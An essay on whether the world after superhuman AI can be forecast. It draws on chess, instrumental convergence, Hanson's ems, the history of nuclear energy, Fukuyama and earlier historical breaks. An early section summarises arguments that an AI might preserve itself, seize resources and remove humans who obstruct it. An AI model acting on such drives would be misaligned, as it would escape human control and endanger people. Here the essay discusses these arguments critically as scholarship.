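In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what it means to believe that Kasparov plays better than some ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and would have guessed the same moves for either. His answer was that the belief is about the final position. He expected it to be one in which Kasparov had won, and a draw or a loss would count against the belief.

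His everyday example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he can predict that it will end up at the airport. He can do this without knowing where the journey starts, as long as he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way.

One unimpressed reader observed that anybody can predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine, although its path is hard to calculate and gravity is not intelligent. Another replied that someone who knew the chances at each bounce could work out where the ball would end up, whereas knowing the chances of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough without also knowing that he is trying to win. A reader who knew control theory offered a closer comparison. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable,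 even though nobody knows when the heating will switch on, because it turns the heating on and off to keep the room at that temperature. This explains Yudkowsky's observation and shows that it applies to much more than minds. But the prediction depends on knowing the goal. A forecaster who believes that the driver is heading for the airport, when he is in fact going home, will be confidently wrong, and a more skilful driver makes this error more certain because he is more likely to get home.

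The rules of chess also make the result easier to predict, because they define winning and restrict players to legal moves. Someone forecasting the actions of a superhuman agent in the world has no complete list of the possible moves, or even of the possible results.

Earlier results are scarce too, and forecasts are poor without them. Before his match, Lee expected to beat AlphaGo easily. The only professional it had publicly beaten was Fan Hui, the European champion, who was a much weaker player than Lee, and outsiders had no games to show how much it had improved since. There is no series of earlier contests for an agent that can outdo people at science, business and politics together.

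### Can argument supply the goal?

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed a way to forecast a machine's behaviour without knowing its goal. A system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it stays in operation, keeps the same goal, improves its abilities and acquires resources. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* under the name *instrumental convergence*. He concluded that a superintelligence with no malice towards people could still have reason to get rid of them, because they might obstruct it and are made of matter it could use.

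In Arbital's example, an engineer who found superconducting cables in a giant alien machine could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. An observer may thus be surer of an agent's methods than of its aims. The rough equivalent in chess is the queen, which players of every style try to keep because it is useful in almost any plan. But Yudkowsky listed the prediction that Kasparov would keep his queen safe among his less reliable ones, since a strong player sometimes gives it up for reasons that a weak one has not seen. A superintelligence might likewise give up resources, or even its own survival, if that served its goal better.

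The philosopher Steve Petersen takes Bostrom's scenario seriously but disputes what the machine's goal is likely to be. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he argues that a machine that had to learn complicated final goals would also have to reason about them, which might lead it to give weight to the goals of others and so to behave ethically. If he is right, the general intelligence that makes the machine dangerous in Bostrom's argument could make it considerate. This is a possibility rather than a forecast, and it depends on a disputed link between reasoning well about goals and having good ones.

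J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, questioned the convergence in 2024. Using decision theory, he asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open, but he did not find the other tendencies on Bostrom's list. The argument from arbitrary goals is therefore much weaker than it appears. Engineers do not pick goals at random, though, so someone who knew more about how a particular machine acquired its goals could reasonably reach a different estimate.

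### Hanson's method: start from competition

Economists regularly predict prices without knowing what any single buyer is thinking. Hanson applied this approach in *The Age of Em* (2016) to a world of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. He assumed that ems are cheap to make, usually assumed competitive markets with little regulation, and then applied standard results from economics and other sciences.

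The wage forecast shows how the method works. Once an employer can copy a suitable worker, an em that asks for more than it costs to run can lose its job to a copy that asks for less. Competition then pushes wages down towards the full cost of the hardware, as the book predicts in a passage that Econlib quotes. This would happen whatever the ems were thinking about, as long as they or their owners wanted the work. In the 1998 email debate, Finney had already suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be among the simple things people could predict about posthumans. Hanson later told The Not Unreasonable Podcast that competition was one of the most robust guides to strange worlds, though he acknowledged that it might become more limited.

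According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expected the em economy to double at least once a month, while the present world economy takes about fifteen years to double. Two years of such growth would leave human output thousands of times smaller than that of the ems, and perhaps billions of times smaller. The range is this wide because ten doublings multiply an economy by about a thousand, and thirty by about a billion. A threefold error in the doubling time therefore becomes a millionfold error in size, which makes the amount of change much harder to predict than its direction.

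Writing for Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan, a friendly critic, objected to the book's psychology. He accused Hanson of claiming to avoid the philosophy of mind while quietly assuming that ems are as human as anyone else. He also complained that the book says very little about the lives of biological humans. Hanson replied that most of his predictions would hold even if Caplan's main criticisms were correct, and challenged him to check five pages chosen at random. Caplan did so in *Hanson's Predictions* and remained sceptical. Checking which forecasts still hold when the assumptions change is a sensible test, because a prediction that holds for many kinds of mind is more useful than one that needs ems to be human.

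Caplan's objection also limits what the book can show about Vinge's claim. Ems are copies of people, so a forecaster can draw on what is known about human motives. They are numerous and fast, but they are mostly the weakly superhuman minds that Vinge thought people might understand. Hanson does not claim to see much beyond the age of em. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that it would end when the economy changed again into "something new, I know not what". He offered the scenario as one of many worth studying, with at least a one percent chance of happening.

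### How precise such a forecast can be

Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, a message to an email list, noted that a Singularity defined as the point beyond which prediction becomes meaningless depends on the observer, since it would vanish for anyone who found one meaningful prediction about the later world. By that standard the strict version of Vinge's claim fails, because it is meaningful to predict that a much more capable agent will achieve its goal despite weaker opponents. But this prediction depends on what the goal is and how much more capable the agent is. Without a record of results, nobody can express the gap in capability as a rating difference or the expected result as a figure such as 0.91.

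A portrait caption in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes Bostrom as saying that humanity's very long-term future "may be relatively easy to predict". This claim has the same form as a chess forecast, in which the end of the game is easier to predict than the middle. But a chess player knows that the game will end, and roughly when. To forecast a civilisation's end state, Bostrom has to argue which states are stable and which agents are likely to reach them.

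When two machines are evenly matched, Elo's formula gives each an expected score of one half, so their strength does not help predict the winner. Hanson's approach has an advantage here, because competition can drive wages towards costs no matter which firm or machine wins. It loses that advantage if one agent becomes strong enough to end the competition, which is when the chess argument works best. A forecaster therefore has to judge how power will be divided before choosing a method. Even with the right method, she cannot predict a date or know which moves to guard against.

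## Nuclear energy, 1914–1946: can future knowledge be predicted?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the course of history is unpredictable in every age, with or without superhuman minds, because discoveries keep creating possibilities that nobody knew about. Nuclear energy is a good test of his argument because a novelist described atomic bombs in 1914, thirty-one years before anyone exploded one, and several physicists who worked on the problem in between recorded what they expected.

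### Popper's argument and two later versions

Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against what he called historicism, the attempt to find laws of historical development and use them to foretell the next stages of history. Marxism was his best-known example. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay, quotes the book's preface, in which Popper said that his older arguments had shown historicism to be a poor method without refuting it. He now claimed to have a refutation "for strictly logical reasons". In outline, it runs:

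1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that yields predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism therefore fails in its main aim.

Mises Wire mentions but sets aside the objection that Marx predicted only tendencies, which other events might prevent. If that is right, Popper was wrong to count Marxism as historicism, but Popper's argument would be unaffected.

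The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Popper defended it by saying that if knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will first learn tomorrow. He applied this to machines too, arguing that a calculating machine cannot predict its own future results by scientific methods because it has to do the calculations to get them.

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion has never heard of a wheel, so the man describes the rim, spokes and hub. He then realizes that his prediction is now false, because he has just invented the wheel himself. MacIntyre concluded that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent.

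The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, separates prediction from prophecy. According to a Times Higher Education review of his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, prediction draws rationally on present knowledge, while prophecy comes from an inability to imagine future knowledge. Deutsch goes further than Popper's outline by holding, in a passage Zender quotes in reading notes, that no good explanation can give even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. On this view, people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power at all, so they did not consider it unlikely.

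### Wells: the right goal by the wrong method

Wells (1914) described nuclear energy in some detail in his novel *The World Set Free*, and acknowledged taking long passages from a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. Scientists already knew that uranium and radium release energy as their atoms slowly break up. A professor in the novel tells his audience that fourteen ounces of uranium contain at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal, and that nobody has any idea how to release it faster. The figure was cautious, since the complete fission of that much uranium would release several times more.

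Wells therefore had to make up the method. His chemist, Holsten, makes a speck of bismuth explode in 1933, which eventually leaves gold. Practical use takes another twenty years, and in 1956 a world war begins in which atomic bombs destroy the major cities. The story contains no neutrons, which James Chadwick discovered only in 1932, and no chain reaction. This supports Popper's second premise, because Wells could not describe a discovery that nobody had made. But he could still say that people would one day release the energy in atoms.

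The novel also weakens Deutsch's example. Wells's narrator says that Soddy, Ernest Rutherford and William Ramsay were already discussing how to tap atomic energy at the beginning of the twentieth century. The example would work better for 1890, before anyone knew about radioactivity. Once scientists had measured the energy, people could expect someone to look for a way to release it.

Wells deserves little credit for the date of 1933, although the physicist Leo Szilard did think of the nuclear chain reaction that year. In a preface of 1921 Wells called himself "rather a slow prophet" and explained that he had set the war late partly to avoid shocking sceptical readers and partly to give the chemist time. He added that even 2056 might not be too late for the release of atomic energy. The novel itself gives reason to distrust such dates, with the example of Hero of Alexandria, who knew the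 power of steam nineteen hundred years before anybody made practical use of it.

Wells also admitted that far more of the story's predictions were wrong than right. People remember the atomic bombs because somebody later built them. A fair estimate of how often such forecasts succeed would also have to count the inventions that other novelists predicted and nobody ever built.

### Rutherford and Szilard in September 1933

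At a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed a quarter of a century's work on changing one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, ended its account of his talk with a warning to those hoping for a source of power that "such expectations are the merest moonshine".

The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends the remark. Rutherford was discussing reactions that physicists set off by firing protons from John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton's new accelerator, and this was a hopelessly inefficient way to get energy. He also knew how much energy the nucleus contained. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared its release before people had learned to live in peace.

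The defence covers only part of what Rutherford is reported to have said. In a fuller version from a 1939 biography, he said that people could not control atomic energy to any commercial value, and that he believed "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". His judgement of proton beams was a correct prediction from known physics, but the word "ever" extended it to any method nobody had yet thought of. Popper's argument applies to this pessimistic forecast as much as to optimistic ones, because predicting that no method will be found is also a claim about future knowledge.

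Szilard had read Wells's book in Berlin in 1932 and taken it as fiction. Within days of Rutherford's speech, he came up with one missing idea. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), he recalls walking through London, thinking about a newspaper report of the speech, and stopping at a red light. As he crossed the street, it occurred to him that an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. *Leo Szilard*, a short history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, traces the idea to Chadwick's discovery of the neutron.

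A chain reaction avoids the inefficiency of proton beams because it produces the neutrons that keep it going. If each neutron leads on average to *k* more, one neutron becomes *k*^*n* after *n* steps. The reaction keeps growing only if *k* is above one. Yudkowsky uses this threshold in his comparison with machine intelligence. With *k* equal to two, eighty steps give about 10^24 neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface, so the material must exceed a critical mass.

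Szilard worked out these general rules in patent applications that he began filing in March 1934. Because he had read Wells, he knew what they might lead to, and he assigned the important patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He still needed an element that fit the rules. His first candidate was beryllium, which seemed heavy enough to split into lighter particles and release a neutron. But the calculation depended on a published mass of helium that was wrong, and beryllium turned out to be stable. He thought of having someone test all ninety-two elements, but found no physicist who was enthusiastic.

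MacIntyre's example of the wheel fits this stage poorly. Describing a wheel is nearly enough to make one, since wood is easy to find. Szilard had described a chain reaction exactly, but nobody could tell whether a suitable material existed in nature. For five years, forecasters could name a chain reaction, look for one and bet on it, but nobody could build one.

### From fission to a bomb on paper

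After more experiments, with indium, Szilard gave up, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. At almost the same time, the chemist Otto Hahn found in Berlin that uranium splits in two when it absorbs a neutron. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the physics of this process, called fission, over the Christmas holidays. Szilard heard of it in January and telegraphed the Admiralty to cancel his letter. He had understood better than anyone what such a discovery would mean, but this did not help him predict that it was about to happen.

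Fission made a chain reaction possible only if it released neutrons, which Szilard thought it should. By Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter in the field, called this a remote possibility and, when pressed, said ten percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means that people may die of it. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn ran the experiment in New York and saw the neutrons in a single afternoon.

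Fermi's estimate is a problem for the stronger form of Deutsch's claim. It concerned a question that new knowledge would settle, and it mattered because physicists had to decide whether to publish before they knew the answer. Deutsch could reply that Fermi was guessing at an existing fact of nature, since uranium either released neutrons or did not, whatever anyone discovered. The distinction is fair, but in 1939 the chance of a bomb depended heavily on this fact, so anyone who refused to estimate whether uranium released neutrons would have had trouble judging that chance.

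By early 1940, Frisch was in Birmingham with another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls. Niels Bohr had predicted that the fission came mainly from uranium-235, a light form that makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Frisch asked what would happen with a large amount of it in pure form. They put rough numbers into a formula that Peierls had published the year before and got a critical mass of about 600 grams. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms and attributes the error to an overestimate of how readily the nuclei undergo fission. Since mass grows with the cube of the radius, their radius was too small by a factor of only about four.

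Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, told the British government that a bomb was possible. They expected an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, which was far too low but still far more powerful than an ordinary 500-pound bomb. They proposed keeping the uranium in two pieces, each below the critical size, and bringing them together quickly, as the Hiroshima bomb later did. The critical size was the main gap in their knowledge, and they said a small sample of separated uranium would settle it. Reed (2024), in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum*, judges the analysis fundamentally sound despite the error in the critical mass.

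Unlike Wells, they could by then find most of what they needed to know in print, but they still missed a good deal. They thought that separating enough uranium would take several months in the most favourable case, but the first bomb exploded more than five years later. They also did not mention plutonium, an artificial element that chemists first identified in the winter of 1940–41 and that was later used in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

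### Forecasts of the world after the bomb

Vinge's claim concerns life after a break, and the nuclear record contains checkable forecasts about that too. The earliest good one is in the memorandum. Although Frisch and Peierls wrote that they did not feel competent to discuss strategy, they argued that no shelter could protect people on a large scale, so if Germany had the bomb, the most effective reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They wanted Britain to start production even if it never meant to attack. Reed sees the later doctrine of mutually assured destruction in this argument.

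In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), Bernard Brodie, a military strategist at Yale, wrote that armed forces had so far existed mainly to win wars, but that their chief purpose must now be to avert them. To do this, a country had to be able to strike back after a surprise attack. He saw that a larger stockpile would bring little advantage once each side had enough bombs to destroy the other's economy. He also expected other powers to be able to produce bombs in quantity within five to ten years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and had a growing stockpile by the early 1950s. The United States and the Soviet Union then threatened each other for four decades without fighting a nuclear war.

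This is a strong record, but part of it was advice, and a statement about what armed forces must do can come true because governments read it and act on it. The absence of nuclear war is also a single outcome, which is not enough to separate the effect of deterrence from luck. It is also consistent with a forecast that gave a one in three chance of nuclear war by 1990.

Wells had expected atomic war to lead to world government. In his novel, the bombs dwarf every international quarrel (passage quoted in Ptak, 2018), and the surviving leaders set up a single government for the world. By 1921 he had seen one great war fail to produce this result. In his preface that year, he compared his imagined conference with the weak League of Nations and suggested that the disaster had perhaps not been vast or swift enough. He still held to his main thesis that science had made separate sovereign states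 impossible and that clinging to them would bring more and more disasters.

After 1945 many people returned to this thesis. Bertrand Russell gave it a deadline in his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*. He expected that before the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, human life would end, humanity would return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government would hold a monopoly of the major weapons. None of these had happened by 2000. His exception for the unforeseeable does little to excuse the forecast, since Brodie had already described a fourth possibility in 1946, in which rival states stay armed and afraid. Albert Einstein made a less risky forecast in *The Atlantic* in 1945. He wrote that war was sure to come as long as powerful sovereign nations existed, but he declined to say when, so no number of peaceful years can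 prove him wrong.

Brodie and Russell both knew what the bomb could do, and neither forecast depended on a further discovery in physics. Brodie relied on a physical limit, the lack of any adequate defence, and on the ordinary wish of governments to keep their cities. Russell relied on a much less secure assumption, that rival states could not live under such a threat for fifty years. His forecast therefore failed for a reason that has little to do with Popper's argument.

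### How much the argument excludes

Popper did not claim that every social forecast is impossible. He allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, as in economics, and applied his refutation only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences events. Brodie's account of deterrence fits comfortably within this allowance. So does Szilard's conclusion in 1931 that Hitler would come to power, which he drew from the readiness of Germans around him to ask what good their opposition would do. (He told the story decades later, when it was easy to remember the right signs.)

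With that qualification the argument is sound, but its third step is much weaker than it sounds. Nobody could have predicted the content of the discovery of fission without making the discovery. But people could predict that somebody would try to release atomic energy, and give reasons for expecting success. Such a forecast is never safe. Alchemists also had a clear goal, and they pursued it for centuries with methods that could never have reached it. Wells's goal was more promising because radium was already releasing atomic energy by itself.

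Physical limits are a firmer basis for prediction. An engineer in 1913 could have said that no chemical explosive would ever match the energy in the same weight of uranium, and no later discovery has overturned this. Rutherford, by contrast, mistook the limits of one apparatus for limits of nature.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who wrote *Predicting the Future* (1998), defended much of Popper's second premise. He argued that future science will answer questions that nobody can yet ask, because each answer raises new questions in terms that did not exist before. But he also stressed that less detailed forecasts are safer. The nuclear forecasts follow this pattern closely. In 1914, "somebody will release atomic energy" was a safer prediction than "a chemist will do it with bismuth", but much less useful to anyone who wanted to build a reactor or prevent a war.

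The first premise raises a different problem. To reach a conclusion about the future, Popper has to assume that knowledge will keep shaping history, so his argument against historical predictions depends on at least one broad prediction. His defenders can accept this fairly easily, because the assumption does not tell anyone which way events will go.

Popper's argument was as true in 1850 as in 1933, and it will be true after any machine that people build, so it cannot identify one moment when prediction fails. Someone who believes the Singularity is such a moment could answer that discoveries will come faster and forecasts will go out of date sooner. About twelve years passed between Szilard's idea and the first bomb, and faster researchers might cover the same ground in months. Popper's argument does not show that discovery will speed up, however, so that claim needs its own evidence.

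Vinge expected a prediction horizon because who does the thinking would change. People still made the decisions after 1945, so the nuclear record cannot be used to test that reason.

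## The end of history: Fukuyama, religious comparisons and earlier breaks

In the summer of 1989 Francis Fukuyama, then deputy director of policy planning at the US State Department, suggested that history might be coming to an end. He thought the final great change had already happened and that he could describe the result, whereas Vinge held that nobody can foresee what follows the next one. Ten years later Fukuyama withdrew part of his claim, for a reason similar to Vinge's.

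### What Fukuyama thought had ended

Fukuyama (1989), in *End of History*, used "history" as the German philosopher Hegel had, to mean a sequence of large ideas about how people should live together, each replaced by a better one. History in this sense ends when there is no better idea left to find, though events continue. Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who taught Hegel's philosophy in Paris in the 1930s, dated this end to 1806, the year Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena. He thought nobody had since improved on the ideals of the French and American revolutions, which had only spread to more places.

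Fukuyama argued by elimination. Liberal democracy had faced two serious rivals in the twentieth century. Fascism lost its appeal when it led its followers to ruin in 1945, and communism was losing its own because its leaders no longer believed that it worked better. He then considered religion and nationalism. He thought that only Islam offered a religious state as an alternative, and that it attracted few non-Muslims. Most nationalist movements wanted independence and had no general plan for organising a society.

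Wars and terrorist attacks do little to refute Fukuyama's thesis, which requires only that states stop claiming to represent a higher form of society. He expected terrorism and ethnic violence to continue and perhaps increase, and he thought neither Russia nor China was likely to become liberal in the foreseeable future. The thesis is hard to resolve as a forecast because it has no date and people could argue for years about which doctrines count as serious rivals. But a large state could refute it by developing a new system that people elsewhere came to prefer.

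The essay also contains narrower forecasts that are easier to check. Fukuyama found it "curious" that people expected post-communist Russia to return to the czars' foreign policy, because he thought the Second World War had thoroughly discredited territorial conquest. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He had seen some of the danger, since he described the Soviet Union as at a fork in the road and its ultranationalists as passionate believers. He also doubted that the 20,000 or more Chinese students then in the West would be content to leave China out of the democratic trend once they ran the country, but the Communist Party still governs China in 2026.

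In 1999 *The National Interest*, which had published the essay, printed six replies to Fukuyama's reassessment of it as *Responses to Fukuyama* (by Mansfield, Wilson and colleagues). The political theorist Harvey Mansfield thought the original thesis read too much into the fall of communism. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb thought Fukuyama dismissed too many inconvenient events, including the nationalist wars in the Balkans. The columnist Robert Samuelson doubted that the liberal world was internally stable, because markets had grown beyond the reach of national regulators and ageing populations would strain public budgets.

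Joseph Nye, a political scientist, thought the main trends had held up well so far, but he asked what could reverse them. The possibilities he listed included a long economic downturn, a terrorist attack comparable to Pearl Harbor, and a revived Russia or a stronger China with an expansionist ideology. He attached no probabilities to these, so nobody can score him as a forecaster. Still, his list would have helped readers know what to watch for before the September 11 attacks in 2001, the financial crisis in 2008 and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014.

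### How science reopened the question

According to The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again*, Fukuyama denied in his reassessment, "Second Thoughts", that Russia's stalled reforms or the Asian financial crisis had refuted him. He said his critics had missed the real weakness in his argument, which was that history cannot end "as long as modern natural science has no end". He expected genetic engineering to produce a new type of human being within the next few generations, something the radical ideologies of the past had tried and failed to do. People might, for example, breed out violence. He saw an early sign of this change in the wide use of Ritalin and Prozac, which alter behaviour and mood.

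Fukuyama's original argument depends on human nature staying roughly constant. He argued that liberal democracy wins because people everywhere want prosperity and recognition as equals, and it gives them both. If engineers could change what people want, another system might suit the changed people better. He concluded that "a new, posthuman history will begin", but did not say what it would be like.

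In Fukuyama's 1992 book-length version of the thesis, modern natural science is "the regulator" of history, as The Daily Economy's *As the World Gets Messier and Messier* notes. It drives very different societies towards the same institutions. By 1999 he thought science could also carry societies past the point where he had expected them to stop.

Robin Fox, an anthropologist who also replied to the reassessment, called this a special case of Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge. He was right about the claim that science has no end, which Fukuyama could have made in 1989, or Hegel in 1806. But the claim that human nature may change is a separate argument, much closer to Vinge's point about who does the thinking. Himmelfarb took this second argument seriously, and wrote that a new human nature would go beyond "any recognizable polity, society or history".

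The biologist E. O. Wilson was confident that humans would "never choose to become posthuman". Most traits depend on many genes, he explained, and most genes affect more than one trait, so changing a gene is likely to have unexpected side effects. He suspected that by the time geneticists understood these side effects well enough, a moral argument would keep people from going beyond gene therapy and minor enhancement. Like Rutherford's remark about atomic energy, this forecast is too strong because of one word. "Never" requires every society with the technology to refuse it for as long as the technology exists.

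Fukuyama developed his worry in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). According to Prospect's *after humanity*, he was most concerned about drugs that reshape personality, much longer lives, and the genetic improvement of humans. A Publishers Weekly review, *Our Posthuman Future*, reports that he also thought governments could enforce limits on biotechnology. In a talk on the book, Fukuyama (2002) wanted to steer the technology towards therapy and away from redesigning people.

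Biological enhancement was one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, but he thought a ban would only let someone else get there first. If Fukuyama is right that a ban can be enforced, people can choose to prevent the break, and forecasting it requires forecasting politics. Fukuyama also came to focus less exclusively on this danger. BioEdge's *A Bioethics Challenge at the End of History* records that his later afterword to the 1992 book listed biological self-manipulation as only one of four challenges, alongside Islam, global governance and failed states.

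### A final state or a horizon

Like end-of-history claims, the Singularity divides the past from a very different future and puts that break close to the author's own time. Hegel, Kojève and Fukuyama thought they lived just after the decisive change, while Vinge thought he lived just before it.

Fukuyama and Vinge differ in what they say about the world that follows. Fukuyama described it in dispiriting detail, as a time of economic calculation, technical problem-solving and consumer demand, without art or philosophy. He wondered whether "centuries of boredom" might start history again. Vinge called the later world opaque, which makes his claim harder to refute. It also means that he was not announcing an end, since a great deal could happen beyond a prediction horizon, including further breaks.

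The molecular biologist Gunther Stent had predicted a more complete ending in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), arguing that progress itself would stop, perhaps within a generation or two. He thought that many sciences have a limited subject, and that his own had already solved the central problems of heredity. In his view, artists had thrown off so many conventions that they had little left to rebel against, and comfort would weaken the ambition that drives discovery. He expected a peaceful, leisured society and took Polynesia as his model.

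Stent took the great speed of progress as evidence that it must soon stop, while Vinge saw similar acceleration and expected an upward break. The data available to them were consistent with both conclusions, because a logistic curve looks like an exponential until it nears its ceiling. A forecaster needs an independent estimate of the ceiling to choose between them.

Stent's estimate for his own field was soon out of date. By 1973 biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. This was the beginning of genetic engineering, which Fukuyama later blamed for reopening history. But Stent did write, as Vinge pointed out in his 1993 essay, that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his projections.

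Mansfield offered a reason why people who believe in progress keep concluding that history has an end. He argued that progress towards a better life must lead to a perfect one, because otherwise nobody could tell whether history was going forwards or backwards. This seems too strong. People don't need a picture of a perfect world to judge that a world without smallpox is better than one with it.

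### The comparison with religion

Critics sometimes call the Singularity "the rapture of the nerds". Some Protestants believe that in the Rapture, Christ will lift the faithful out of the world before its final troubles. The critics are mocking programmers for expecting much the same thing from computers.

In his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found dissatisfaction with the present world, the expectation that a far better one will soon replace it, and the promise of new bodies fit to live there. In the modern books, the new body is a machine that runs a copy of a person's mind.

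The philosopher Diane Proudfoot focused on this last promise in her essay "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" (2012). The promise depends on the idea that a person is a pattern of information, which survives as long as some machine carries it. But a computer could run the same pattern twice, and it is hard to see how two separate beings could both be the person who died. This is a serious objection to the hope of immortality, but it has no bearing on whether superhuman machines will appear or whether people could predict what they would do.

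The forecast's resemblance to religious belief does not show that it is false. People told stories about human flight for thousands of years, and those stories were no evidence against the aeroplane. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson wrote that Kurzweil promises "the dreams of the ancient religions", including eternal life, but he considered Kurzweil a humane idealist and not a fanatic. As his title suggests, Aaronson thought the Singularity was further off than Kurzweil did.

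The religious comparison also fits some versions of the idea much better than others. Good's argument about machines that design machines contains no promise of salvation, and Vinge thought the change might kill everyone. Vinge's view still has something in common with religious accounts of the end of the world, in which most people have traditionally fared badly. The charge of religious thinking is also easy to make, and the National Association of Scholars' *Francis Fukuyama's God That Failed* accuses Fukuyama, too, of a "religious commitment" to a history with a liberal end.

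The religious comparison still gives a reason for caution, because people who hope to escape death through the Singularity have a motive to expect it early. Their dates need especially careful checking. Such expectations also have a poor record. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ's return on 22 October 1844, and many gave away their property beforehand. Someone who groups the Singularity with predictions of that kind will start with a very low probability, but a higher one is reasonable for someone who groups it with the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, which also foresaw an enormous change from a few pages of reasoning. The estimate depends mostly on the choice of group, and only evidence about the machines can justify that choice.

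### The industrial revolution as an earlier singularity

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) proposed that the great break was the industrial revolution and that it had ended by the close of 1918. (In physics, an observer's past light cone contains all the events that could have affected her by now.) Vinge had heard a similar claim from an audience member at the 1982 conference.

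Shalizi's post is a short, half-joking checklist of things people expect from the Singularity that have already happened. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed at long-range prediction. Technology changed how people lived and thought, and overcame old limits of distance and time. People embraced a fusion with their machines. Vast, inhuman systems for processing information, namely markets and bureaucracies, emerged and spread relentlessly, operating without regard for the people who run them.

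Building on the post, the economist Brad DeLong wrote that even in the oldest professions, the pattern of working life is now almost unrecognisable compared with that of earlier generations. He divided the change into two periods, 1750 to 1870 and 1870 to 2010. The second period ends 92 years after Shalizi's singularity was over, which suggests that this break had no sharp boundary.

Some people around 1750 foresaw particular changes remarkably well. In December 1750 the young French scholar Turgot, later a finance minister, compared colonies to fruit that stays on the tree only until it is ripe, and said that America would one day break away. In 1751 Benjamin Franklin estimated that the population of the British colonies was doubling about every twenty-five years, and wrote that within a century most English people would live on the American side of the Atlantic. The United States census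 of 1850 counted about 23 million people, and the 1851 census of England and Wales counted about 18 million. Franklin was right about the population, but he wrongly expected the growing colonies to strengthen the British Empire.

Industrialization was much harder to foresee. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines since 1712, so an observer in 1750 could have examined the Industrial Revolution's central machine without guessing what it would do. Economists who lived through the early decades did little better. Adam Smith thought in 1776 that a country's soil, climate and situation limited its wealth, and that wages would be low once it reached that limit. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep pushing the poor back towards bare subsistence. Over the next century, Britain's population more than tripled and wages rose substantially. Both men had reasoned well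 from nearly all the history they had, which contained no example of lasting growth in income per person.

This supports Shalizi's claim that long-range forecasts failed. It is much weaker evidence that prediction failed completely, because Turgot and Franklin were right about important things. An earlier break also doesn't make a later one less likely and, if anything, shows that such breaks can happen. Hanson has used past jumps in the growth rate to estimate how large the next one might be.

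Shalizi's comparison of markets with superhuman minds is a problem for Vinge whether or not he accepts it. If markets count as superhuman, then superhuman systems are partly predictable, because economists can predict that a bad harvest will raise the price of bread. If they don't, the industrial revolution lacked the one feature that is supposed to produce Vinge's horizon, so it can't be used as an example of one. Rejecting the comparison seems better, because markets and bureaucracies are made up of people, and a reader of Adam Smith can understand what those people want.

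### Do people overrate their own moment?

The writer Freddie deBoer, in *History is Long and There's Nothing Special About Now*, suggests that people make all these claims because they think they are special, and so think their own time is too. The suspicion is reasonable. Himmelfarb recalled a lecture from early in the Second World War in which a distinguished expert assured his students that nationalism was dying. Fox complained that philosophers of history usually consider about five thousand years and ignore the millions of years of human evolution before them, so what they take for the end of the story may be only an episode in it.

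*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), a well-known psychology paper, seems to offer evidence for this explanation. The researchers studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the first study, 7,519 volunteers filled in a short personality questionnaire. The researchers asked half of them, chosen at random, to answer as they would have ten years earlier, and the other half to answer as they expected to in ten years. They then compared the change that people of a given age predicted with the change that people ten years older remembered. Eighteen-year-olds, for example, predicted less change than twenty-eight-year-olds reported, and the pattern continued through adult life.

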